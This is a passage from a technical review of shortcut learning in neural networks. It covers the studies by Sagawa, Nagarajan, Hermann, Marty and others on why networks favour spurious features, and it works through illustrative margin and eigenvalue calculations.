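Lyu and Li's normalized margin provides some protection. For fully connected ReLU networks, it is a lower bound on each training example's distance from the boundary. For other feedforward ReLU networks, dividing it by a constant that limits how much the network can stretch distances gives such a bound. But raising a lower bound doesn't maximize the distance, and the bound can be small and slow to improve. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, the normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell increased it to about 0.0012. Lyu and Li also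 found that training longer noticeably improved robustness to small input changes on both training and test images.

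## Why can a larger model rely more on a shortcut?

A maximum-margin classifier can use a shortcut for most of the data if it can fit the exceptions with only a small increase in weight norm. Larger models usually have more ways to fit individual examples, so they might rely more on shortcuts. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CelebA and Waterbirds in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020).

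They trained their models with reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that every group counts equally. For CelebA they varied the width of a convolutional network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they computed up to 10,000 random ReLU features from the output of a fixed, pretrained image network and trained only a linear classifier on those features. The table gives the error on the worst group of test images.

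| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | All sizes, no reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |

The best small models still made errors on the training data, with error rates of 12.4 percent on the worst group in CelebA and 17.7 percent on the worst group in Waterbirds. The large models fitted every training example and had lower average test error, but they did worse on the smallest groups.

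The experiments show that reweighting protects the minority groups in a small model but stops protecting them once the model can fit all the training data. They don't show that size alone makes a network use a shortcut, because worst-group error was high at every size without reweighting.

Subsampling had the opposite effect. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples at random until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 percent of CelebA and 4.6 percent of Waterbirds. Larger models did better on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent and an average error of 11.1 percent. The best reweighted network had almost the same average error, 11.3 percent, although it trained on about 30 times as much data.

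Real groups can differ in more than the shortcut, so the researchers repeated the test on 3,000 artificial examples in which nothing else differed. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5 percent, from a small model, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55 percent. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did best. Increasing model size raised worst-group error more when the majority group was larger and when the shortcut was less noisy relative to the core feature.

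### The price of memorizing exceptions

To explain these results, Sagawa and colleagues analyze a linear model whose inputs are a core feature, a shortcut and N noise inputs. The core feature is the label plus random variation, so it sometimes indicates the wrong class, unlike a core feature in the strict sense. When N is large, the model can memorize an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to the weights, as in the earlier analysis by Puli and colleagues.

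Each memorized example adds to the squared length of the weight vector. A classifier that uses a nearly noiseless shortcut has to memorize only the minority examples, so its squared length grows with their number. A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorize a fixed share of all the examples, because the core feature is too weak or misleading on them. If the minority is small enough, the shortcut gives the shorter weight vector, so the maximum-margin classifier, which has the shortest weight vector, uses the shortcut.

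They prove that with enough noise inputs, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of some group, whereas a reweighted model with no noise inputs can keep its error below one quarter in every group. The theorem's conditions are far more extreme than those in the image datasets. At most one training example in 2,001 can belong to the minority, which must contain at least 100 examples, so the training set must have at least about 200,000.

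A smaller calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how the price of memorization changes the solution. The core feature now equals the label exactly and the shortcut has size B = 2. Each of k minority examples has a private noise direction of length 10, in which no other example varies, and the calculation ignores noise in the majority examples. A weight of e/10 along a private direction raises that example's margin by e and adds e²/100 to the squared length of the weight vector. The margin conditions are those of the earlier calculation with noise inputs. They again give 2w_s = 1 − w_c and e = 2(1 − w_c), so the squared length to minimize is

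w_c² + (1 − w_c)²·(1/4 + k/25).

Writing A for 1/4 + k/25, the minimum is at w_c = A/(1 + A).

| Minority examples (k) | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Margin from memorization | Margin on a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 1.38 | −0.38 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.98 | +0.02 |

Memorization again contributes nothing to the margin of a new minority example. With 5 exceptions in training, the model fits them all but gets every new one wrong. With 20, it gets new ones right by a small margin, and the change from wrong to right comes at the nineteenth. This happens because using the core feature alone gives a squared length of 1 regardless of the number of exceptions, while memorizing adds more squared length with each one.

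Adding noise inputs of equal variance makes the noise vectors longer, so longer private noise is a simple way to represent a larger model. Sagawa and colleagues instead shrink each noise input as they add more, so the vectors keep about the same length and only become closer to perpendicular. For k = 5, the core feature contributes all of the majority margin when there is no noise, 0.51 of it when the squared length of the noise is 25, and 0.31 when it is 100. Its share falls to 0.20 as the noise grows without limit, because memorizing the exceptions then takes almost no weight and they no longer influence how the model divides its output between the features. The weaker feature had the same share in the first linear model in this subject, where both features predicted every label and one was twice as strong.

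Reweighting fails in a large model because it leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged. Showing the effect of subsampling requires giving the majority examples private noise too. With 95 majority and 5 minority examples, all with noise of length 10, the core feature contributes 0.26 and the shortcut 0.53, so the model misclassifies new minority examples by a margin of 0.27. Removing 90 majority examples reduces the shortcut's weight to zero, because the shortcut then agrees with the label only half the time. The core feature's contribution drops to 0.09, since the model fits the ten remaining examples mostly by memorizing their noise, but it classifies new examples from every group correctly.

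### Geometric and statistical skew

In the model of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature is noisy, which readily explains why a classifier would rely on the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why networks use shortcuts even when the core feature determines every label. They study tasks without other complications, in which the core feature has the same distribution in training and testing. The shortcut takes two values, varies independently of the core feature within each class, and has its own input coordinate.

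If the core feature is a single number equal to the label, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, as in the earlier example without noise. Nagarajan and colleagues investigated how real data differ from this case. They split handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and computed enough random ReLU features to make the classes linearly separable. They then fitted maximum-margin classifiers to training sets of different sizes and found that larger sets required longer weight vectors.

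The minority is a small dataset, so it needs a much shorter weight vector than the whole training set does. A classifier can therefore save length by using the shortcut for the majority and the remaining inputs for the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in length geometric skew. If R is the length needed for the minority alone divided by the length needed for all the examples, both without the shortcut, their theorem for a shortcut of size 1 gives

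1 − 2√R ≤ w_s ≤ 1/R − 1.

At R = 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. At R = 0.95, the weight is at most about 0.05. For values in between such as 0.4, the bounds are too wide to be very informative. The example with private noise directions has the same skew, with R = 0.22 for 5 minority examples and 0.41 for 20.

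The theorem assumes the growth in length. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult examples.

A maximum-margin classifier depends only on where the training examples lie, so it isolates geometric skew from the effects of unfinished training. On the digits, its accuracy on images with the shortcut reversed fell steadily as the researchers strengthened the shortcut's correlation with the class in the training data. They also added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, with its colour correlated with the class, and a deep network's accuracy fell by at least 10 points when that correlation changed. They attribute this drop to geometry too, although a network trained by gradient descent may also be affected by the other skew they identify.

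Statistical skew arises from how often each kind of example occurs. The residual weights are similar at the start of training, so the first updates move the shortcut's weight in proportion to 1 − 2q, where q is the minority fraction. The residual weights then shrink, so gradient descent takes extremely long to undo this early movement. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that without geometric skew, the shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature's shrinks like 1/log t, multiplied by a factor that grows with the correlation. The upper bound on this factor is proportional to log((1 − q)/q). The exact solution given earlier for two noiseless features follows the same rule. Its shortcut weight levels off at half of log((1 − q)/q), which is 1.10 for q = 0.1 and 2.30 for q = 0.01.

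To isolate this effect in networks, the researchers built a control dataset with neither skew by making two copies of every image, one with the shortcut agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones 10 to 1. Repeating an example changes its frequency but not its position, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the repeated data were more sensitive to changes in the shortcut than those trained on the control dataset, both for a fully connected network on digits and for a deeper one on CIFAR-10. The digit experiment gives clearer evidence, because the CIFAR-10 version had only 5,000 distinct images and low overall accuracy.

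The distinction between statistical and geometric skew helps explain the results for model size. Reweighting removes statistical skew by giving the minority and majority equal influence on the early updates, but it leaves geometric skew because it can't change the maximum-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that fits all the examples. Subsampling removes both skews because it makes the groups equally frequent and about equally hard to fit. A small model that can't fit every example has no maximum-margin solution to approach, so reweighting continues to affect what it learns.

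### Signs of memorization in networks

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) train a linear model on data with a core feature and a stronger shortcut that matches the label 90 percent of the time. They do this with and without noise that is unique to each example. The model learns the shortcut first in both cases. Without noise, it then has to shift towards the core feature to fit the minority examples, where the shortcut doesn't match the label, and it does well on new minority examples. With noise, it memorizes the minority examples and never makes that shift.

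Their theorem states that with private noise, predictions on new examples follow the shortcut completely. Its conditions seem too weak for this, because they allow far fewer noise inputs than minority examples. With so few noise inputs, a linear model can't memorize all the minority examples, and the earlier calculations suggest it would then favour the core feature.

Bayat and colleagues also use memorization as a training signal. They train two networks on different halves of the data and use each network's predictions on the half it has not seen to adjust the logits of a third. Held-out examples that the first two networks get wrong then have more influence on the third. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 54.3 to 89.9 percent on CelebA and from 66.4 to 88.1 percent on Waterbirds, but by only 0.9 points on the comments dataset CivilComments. An earlier method that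 also uses held-out mistakes to find exceptions did about as well on the two image datasets and better on CivilComments. The gains are evidence that held-out errors identify examples that contradict the shortcut, but weaker evidence that preventing memorization causes the improvement.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports evidence that networks store the exceptions in a small set of neurons, which strongly affect accuracy on minority training examples but have little effect on majority ones. This resembles the private noise directions of the linear models, where the part of the weight vector that fits an exception has almost no effect on other examples.

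### When larger models do no harm

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and language networks of many depths and widths without reweighting. Larger networks never had noticeably higher worst-group error. When networks started from random weights, size made little difference, as Sagawa and colleagues also found for ordinary training. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation is a shortcut for predicting contradiction. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had about 18 percent lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one. On CelebA, larger pretrained networks did about as well as smaller ones.

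Pretraining may make core features easier to use, so the shortcut helps a larger network less. The experiments can't confirm this because they compare networks without measuring how easy each feature is to use.

The way researchers balance the data can reverse the effect of size. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks of 3.4 to 101 million parameters and balanced the classes, which doesn't require knowing each example's group. With a suitable balancing method, increasing size improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points in networks that fitted every training example and by up to 40 points in those that did not. With an unsuitable method or none, increasing size either didn't help or did harm. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 to training on unbalanced classes, but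 Sagawa and colleagues found it under group reweighting.

The best method depends on which class contains the exceptions to the shortcut. On CelebA, the exceptions are blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so discarding examples from the larger class keeps all the blond men and raises their share of the data. On Waterbirds, landbirds over water are a small group within the larger class, so discarding examples from that class removes most of them and lowers worst-group accuracy.

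Training time also matters. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated or upweighted examples from the smaller class, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments first improved, then collapsed as training continued. They believe the networks overfitted the few minority examples in that class after repeatedly seeing them. Stopping early appeared to prevent the collapse. This fits the maximum-margin account, which predicts that the benefit of reweighting fades as training approaches a solution that ignores the weights.

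### Does a penalty on the weights help?

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models. The stronger weight decay kept them from fitting every training example, so reweighting worked again, though average error rose somewhat. On CelebA, a small model still did best. Without reweighting, stronger weight decay didn't help.

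Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, find that a penalty on the weights can also create reliance on a shortcut. They study linear regression with squared error, a penalty of κ times the squared length of the weights, and labels that depend only on the core inputs and noise. To measure shortcut use, they replace each example's core inputs with those of an unrelated example and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. With more examples than inputs and no penalty, this covariance averages zero. As κ grows, it first rises and then falls back towards zero.

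An illustrative calculation with two inputs, one core and one shortcut, shows why. The core input equals the label, both inputs have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and data are unlimited.

| Penalty (κ) | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Ratio of shortcut to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.77 |

A penalty is larger for one large weight than for smaller weights spread across two correlated inputs. At high penalties both weights shrink, which is why the covariance falls. But the ratio keeps rising towards 0.8, so the lower covariance doesn't mean that the model depends less on the shortcut relative to the core feature.

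Bombari and Mondelli prove that when examples far outnumber inputs, the penalty κ with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where a larger κ still increases use of the shortcut. Choosing κ by accuracy on data like the training set therefore favours some reliance on the shortcut, because the shortcut improves predictions on such data.

They connect this to size through a network whose hidden layer has H random, fixed units. When H is much larger than the number of examples n, the network's predictions match those of linear regression with an effective penalty of

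(D/c₁)·(c₂/n + κ/H),

where D is the number of inputs, c₁ measures the linear part of the units' response and c₂ the nonlinear part. The effective penalty is positive even when κ = 0, so a very wide network can use a shortcut that unpenalized linear regression would ignore. In one simulation it was about 0.05 for tanh units, which produced clear shortcut use. For units that were closer to linear it was about 0.005, and shortcut use nearly vanished.

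Without an explicit penalty, H drops out of the formula, so the theorem explains a difference between a linear model and a very wide nonlinear one but doesn't predict that the wide network will keep relying more on the shortcut as it gets wider. The theorem also applies to ordinary training with squared error, whereas the harmful effect of size reported in 2020 appeared under reweighted cross-entropy.

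A larger model can have a wider gap in error between groups even without a shortcut. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares one regression model trained on two groups with separate models trained on each. In this theory, the shared model can have a larger difference in error between the groups than the separate models do, even when the groups are equal in size and the data contain no spurious correlation. This can happen when both the model's parameters and the input variables outnumber the examples, and an intermediate regularization penalty or stopping time can reduce it. A larger model's higher error on the minority group therefore doesn't by itself show that it relies more on a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues provided that evidence for their artificial data with a control that replaced the shortcut with noise, but they had no equivalent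 control for CelebA or Waterbirds.

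## What makes one feature easier to learn than another?

In the models so far, one feature is easier to learn because researchers gave it a larger input, more examples or a larger singular value. None of these choices explains why colour should be easier to learn than shape. Other researchers measure the complexity of the function a network has to compute, but their measures don't always agree with each other, or with those three properties, about which feature is easier.

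### Frequency and signal strength

In the 2018 theorem on gradient starvation, the easier feature is the one that occurs in more examples. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which making a feature more prevalent in the data led networks to learn it earlier and represent it more strongly. But frequency can't explain a preference between two features that both occur in every example.

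Singular values combine a feature's frequency with its size, as the earlier formula for clustered data does. If a feature never occurs alongside another, its squared singular value is proportional to its share of the examples times its squared size. Singular values don't depend on the labels, because changing an example's label only reverses the sign of its row in the matrix. Hermann and colleagues object that the strength measure in *Gradient Starvation* mixes how predictive a feature is with how easy it is to extract. Moving the class averages further apart does make a feature both more predictive and stronger.

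A singular value is also defined only for a fixed list of quantities that the model combines linearly, so the product of two inputs has no singular value of its own unless it is on that list.

### Complexity of the function

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. Under this measure, a feature whose classes can be separated by one straight line is simpler than one whose classes alternate in bands, as in the datasets they built to test it. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, points out that this number is hard to determine outside such artificial data. The measure also ignores the size of the feature, so a signal too faint to matter in practice still counts as maximally simple if it is linear.

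For functions of inputs that equal ±1, another measure is the degree, the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. The parity x₁x₂x₃ and the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ both have degree 3, but the staircase is much easier to learn. The reason lies in the gradients of a single ReLU unit when the inputs are independent and equally often +1 and −1:

1. A unit that is active on every example receives a gradient on its weight for x₁, because the staircase is correlated with x₁.
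2. Suppose this leaves a unit that is active only when x₁ = +1. On those examples the term x₁x₂ equals x₂, so the weight for x₂ now receives a gradient, with an average size of 1/2.
3. A unit that is active only when x₁ and x₂ are both +1 receives a gradient of 1/4 on its weight for x₃.

With the parity alone, the gradients in steps 1 and 2 average zero, because the parity is uncorrelated with any one of its inputs and with the product of any two. A unit that had already reached step 3 would still receive a gradient on its weight for x₃, but no earlier gradient moves a unit there. The leap, the number of inputs a network must learn at once, is therefore 1 for the staircase and 3 for the parity.

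For continuous inputs, researchers often write the function as a sum of waves and count low frequencies as simple. Networks tend to learn low-frequency components first, which is known as spectral bias. Frequency depends on the size of a feature as well as its shape. If an input equals a for one class and −a for the other, the longest wave of height 1 that outputs 1 at a and −1 at −a has a wavelength of 4a. Shrinking a from 1 to 0.05 raises the frequency twentyfold, although a single threshold still separates the classes.

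Networks learn class averages first, then covariances and then more complex statistics, which suggests another measure of how easy a feature is to learn. According to *Position*, language models progress similarly, with early predictions following the frequencies of single words and later ones following pairs and then triples. The paper adds that this order and spectral bias are separate findings, and that neither straightforwardly generalizes the other.

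Ordering features by frequency can give a different result from ordering them by the complexity of their statistics. If the label is the product of two ±1 inputs, the function has a low frequency, changing sign only once along each input, but the classes have the same average and differ only in their covariance. If the input instead runs from −1 to 1 and the label alternates across ten equal strips, the function has a high frequency, but the class averages differ slightly, at 0.1 and −0.1. A network can therefore use the averages to improve a little early on, long before it learns the strips. *Position* suggests, but doesn't test, that both orders might reflect a preference for patterns that occur often, because natural data happens to contain many low-frequency patterns and simple statistics.

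### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues built a dataset in which they could vary how well a feature predicts the label without changing how easy the feature is to extract. Each example starts with two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its number's sign matches the label, so μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9 and μ = 1.04 gives 0.85. The core feature is also sometimes wrong, and is called "core" only because it is the more predictive of the two.

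The researchers then combine the two numbers into a 100-dimensional input. They multiply each number by its own amplification factor and its own random direction vector, then add the two resulting vectors. Raising a feature's amplification factor makes it more available without making it more predictive. The researchers also vary availability by nesting, which passes a feature through a random network of tanh layers, so that a model has to undo more layers to recover it.

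To measure reliance, the researchers present a trained model with 900 combinations of z_s and z_c spread evenly over a grid. If the model's decision ŷ is +1 or −1, then

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|.

A model that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of 1, and one that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1. Shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier, since even the optimal classifier may use the shortcut. In the main experiments, the values of the two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, and the predictivities are 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature. The optimal weight on the shortcut is therefore 0.41 times the weight on the core feature, giving a reliance of about −0.67. A model that relied equally on both features would have a reliance of 0 and therefore a bias of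 0.67.

Eight-layer ReLU networks trained on 3,200 examples relied more on the more available feature when both features were equally predictive. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the available feature. The networks also relied more on a directly embedded feature than on a nested one with the same amplification. These experiments used squared error, so the bias doesn't require cross-entropy loss.

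The researchers repeated the test with images containing a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the two numbers. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, an 18-layer image network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it was less predictive than the square's.

### What the kernel analysis explains

Linear networks showed little of this bias, and Hermann and colleagues offer a theory of why. They replace the trained network with kernel regression, which describes a very wide network in the linearized regime. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression makes predictions for a new input based on its similarity to the training examples. They assume that examples of a class vary very little, and they approximate the kernel of a ReLU network with a quadratic formula.

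The analysis multiplies one feature's amplification by a factor and calculates how much the shape of the learned function changes. In a linear network the shape doesn't change for either feature, so the theory calls the network unbiased. In a ReLU network the two features have different effects, but the difference first appears in the ninth derivative, where it is proportional to

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

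Hermann and colleagues conclude that the network favours the feature with the larger product of amplification (a₁ or a₂) and class average (μ₁ or μ₂). If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the other feature 0.9, amplifying the shortcut by 24 percent would be enough to make the network favour it.

The formula predicts the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size. If the two squared products are 0.6 and 0.4, doubling the amplification of the stronger feature changes the theory's measure of agreement between the old and new functions by about one part in ten million, which is much too small to explain the bias in the experiments.

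The linear result is also limited in scope. In the theory, a linear network's function weights each hidden number by a²μ, so it depends heavily on amplification, as in the first linear model. The linear networks in the experiments avoided this dependence because neither feature was perfectly predictive. The theory assumes almost no variation within a class, so every feature predicts the label nearly perfectly. The evidence linking nonlinearity to shortcut bias therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

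### Changing availability in photographs

Hermann and colleagues also trained image networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird matched the label 99 percent of the time. Making the background more predictive lowered accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed, by much more than it would for an optimal classifier. They infer that the background is more available than the bird. The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the optimal classifier identifies the kind of bird in every image without error. A network trained from scratch on 1,200 photographs has to learn to recognize birds, and a bird it recognizes poorly is a less reliable guide to the label.

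Direct changes to the images give better evidence. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed patches of background, took the colour out of the background, blurred it or added noise to it. Each type of change involved at least 500 training runs. A pretrained network with only its final layer retrained showed similar effects. Some of these changes also make it harder to tell land from water, so they may reduce the background's predictivity as well as its availability. This is less of a concern when removing colour or enlarging the bird than when covering most of the background with noise.

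### The price of a feature in bits

A measure of availability ranks features but doesn't say how much predictivity a learner will give up for an easier one. Marty and colleagues express both in bits. They treat learning as a compression problem, in which a sender must transmit the labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a model and then encodes the labels using that model's predictions. With N examples, the expected length of this two-part code is

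L + N·ℓ,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and ℓ is the average number needed for each label. A confident correct prediction makes a label cheap to encode. A simple model has a small L, and a predictive one has a small ℓ. The cheapest code therefore switches from the simple model to the complex one at

N = (L_complex − L_simple)/(ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex).

Suppose the core feature predicts every label but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. The shortcut disagrees with the label in a fraction q of examples, where q is less than half.

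| Minority fraction (q) | Bits per label using the shortcut | Examples needed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 4,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

If both features predict the label perfectly, the core feature saves no bits however large the dataset, so the compressor never uses it. This prediction of complete neglect doesn't depend on gradients or a particular loss. In the linear models, neglect is usually only partial, because gradient descent divides the output between the features.

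The length of the shortest possible description of a model is its Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Marty and colleagues instead estimate L from learning curves. They make a dataset in which only one feature is informative, train a network on a small part of it and use that network to encode the next block of labels. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat. L is the total number of extra bits this method uses compared with encoding all the labels with the fully trained network. A feature that networks learn from few examples therefore has a short description.

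### Testing the predicted switches

A test of the theory uses handwritten digits split into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In one experiment, the digit always determines the label, and its colour matches the label 75 percent of the time. The theory predicts that networks will rely on colour when data are scarce and on shape when data are plentiful.

In a second experiment, shape predicts only 85 percent of the labels. The data come from two environments in which the colours have opposite meanings, so colour alone does not help predict the label. Each image also has a watermark along one edge, drawn from 50 patterns used only in its environment. A network that memorizes all 100 patterns can identify the environment, interpret the colour and predict every label. The theory predicts that the network will switch from shape to this strategy once there are enough data to make memorizing the patterns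 worthwhile, so more data would make it less reliable in a new environment.

Small fully connected networks switched in both directions. To find out which feature a network used, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. Across all settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. A less predictive colour made the first switch happen earlier, and a larger set of watermarks delayed the second. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory allows a network to use only one feature at a time.

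The agreement is informative because the researchers estimated how hard each feature was to learn separately, then predicted the outcome when the features competed. However, the prediction concerns networks trained on datasets of different sizes. It doesn't describe the order in which a network learns features during one training run, and it doesn't establish whether gradient starvation or something else causes a network to leave a feature out.

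### A faint linear feature against a strong product

Paren suggests that measures of simplicity are likely to be highly correlated in practice, except on specially constructed functions. A linear feature with small values is an exception that doesn't need special construction. For example, if one feature is a single input x₁ and another is the product of two other inputs, x₂x₃, then x₁ is always easier by degree or by number of linear pieces, no matter how small its values are.

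*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) gives a formula that combines a feature's degree with its size. The formula assigns each feature an eigenvalue, and kernel regression learns features with larger eigenvalues from fewer examples. The eigenvalue is c₁ Var(x₁) for x₁ and c₂ Var(x₂) Var(x₃) for x₂x₃, where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the kernel. For the common Gaussian kernel, they are proportional to 1/σ² and 1/σ⁴, where σ is the distance over which the kernel treats inputs as similar.

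The researchers also trained three-layer ReLU networks in the feature-learning regime and found that training time was nearly inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. The following illustration applies that rule to a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 10.

| Feature | Degree | Relative eigenvalue | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ with standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
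| x₂x₃, each with standard deviation 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
| x₁ with standard deviation 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 10 |

The network learns the linear feature before the product when the two are the same size, but after it when the linear feature is a tenth as large. The order reverses when the linear feature's standard deviation is about 0.32.

The experiments support this trade-off for features learned one at a time, since each network learned a single polynomial of either random Gaussian inputs or photographs. The formula also assumes roughly Gaussian inputs, which rules out two features that always predict the same label. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on competing features, but they varied amplification and nesting in separate experiments, so their results don't show how much amplification offsets a given amount of nesting. The earlier comparison of SGD and Muon comes closer to testing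 the trade-off between competing features. With SGD, a spurious pixel did less harm when it was faint, even though a single pixel is a much simpler feature than the shape of a digit.

### Is an easy feature just one that networks learn first?

If "easy" means "learned first", it is true by definition that networks learn easy features first. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) comes close to this problem. It defines a feature's complexity as the number of examples needed to learn it in training, and assumes that shortcuts need far fewer than multi-step reasoning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut by the trained model's errors on examples where two features conflict. That definition is useful for measuring how much the model relies on a shortcut, but it can't explain why the model relies on it.

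Measurements of ease taken during ordinary training can also partly reflect how well a feature predicts the label. Lim and colleagues found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label. On Waterbirds, their measure missed a second shortcut that the network learned more slowly than the true label.

Researchers have avoided a circular definition of "easier" in several ways. Karkada and colleagues calculate their eigenvalues before any training. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks usually preferred whichever feature a linear decoder could read best from the untrained network. Hermann and colleagues changed a property of the input, such as an object's area, and observed the effect. The description length used by Marty and colleagues depends on how quickly a network learns, but they measured it on each feature alone, so it could have failed to predict which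 feature a network favors when features compete.

### Data, architecture or optimizer

In the formula from Karkada and colleagues, the variances come from the data, and the constants c₁ and c₂ come from the kernel, which stands in for the architecture. Both affect how easy a feature is to learn. In the example above, raising σ² from 10 to 100 gives the faint linear feature and the product equal eigenvalues, and raising it further puts the linear feature first, so the same data can produce either order.

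Some of the bias toward simple functions exists before training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that ReLU networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. Paren reviews work that traces this tendency to components such as the activation function, and notes that specially designed activations can produce a bias toward complex functions instead.

Paren's own experiments compare fully connected networks with transformers on parities that use half of the input bits. With 8,000 training examples, both reliably learned parities on 16 bits. With 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps, the fully connected network learned parities on 22 bits, while the transformer did no better than chance on 18. The transformer reached perfect accuracy on 18 bits when trained for ten times as many steps, so it had failed earlier because it learned too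 slowly. Transformers also learned better than fully connected networks from noisy labels, but did worse on long parities. A short, unreliable feature can therefore be easier to learn than a long, reliable one for a transformer but harder for a fully connected network. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

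The optimizer also matters. In deep linear networks, gradient descent learns features in a particular order, and the simplified version of Muon discussed earlier removes that order. What the network has already learned matters too. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network trained to output a linear feature and a highly nonlinear one separately. It learned both perfectly, but the linear feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the nonlinear one for about 5 percent. Training on the nonlinear feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. The gap remains partly because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's signal over more directions in the hidden layer.

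## What does a two-layer network do with one linear and one nonlinear feature?

A linear feature is usually easier to learn than a nonlinear one of similar size, but this only explains why a network learns the nonlinear feature later. To find out whether the delay becomes lasting neglect, theorists study the simplest networks that can represent both features, which have one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit is active (has an output above zero) only when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The linear feature can therefore interfere with the nonlinear one either by raising the margins, which reduces the residual weights as in gradient starvation, or by determining which examples activate a unit.

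### The first gradients favour the linear feature

Shah and colleagues supported their experiments with a theorem about data in which two inputs each predict the label perfectly. The first input, x₁, equals the label. The second, x₂, is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, so no single threshold on it separates the classes. The remaining d − 2 inputs are Gaussian noise.

The network has k hidden units. Their outgoing weights stay fixed at ±1/√k, and their incoming weights start at random with standard deviation 1/(√(dk)·log² d). Training minimizes hinge loss on large batches, and the width k can grow almost as fast as d². After a number of steps that doesn't depend on d, every unit's weight on the linear feature x₁ is about 2/√k in size, while its weight on x₂ is at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d). The weight on x₁ is therefore larger by a factor of at least order √d·log d, and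 the network makes almost no errors on new examples.

The first gradients explain this gap. All margins start near zero, so under hinge loss every example has a residual weight of 1. Every example that activates a unit pushes the unit's weight on x₁ in the same direction. Examples with x₂ = −1 and x₂ = +1 push its weight on x₂ in opposite directions, and examples with x₂ = 0 don't affect that weight. The opposing pushes cancel unless the unit is active more often at one of the two nonzero values. With 10,000 inputs and −1 and +1 equally common, a unit with typical starting weights is active about 0.8 percentage points more often at one value than at the other, which makes its gradient for x₂ about 250 times smaller than its gradient for x₁.

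The final weights give a typical example a margin slightly below 1, and hinge loss stops contributing any gradient once the margin reaches 1. This leaves little signal for learning the nonlinear feature, but the theorem doesn't cover training beyond this point or training with cross-entropy.

### Units cluster around a few directions

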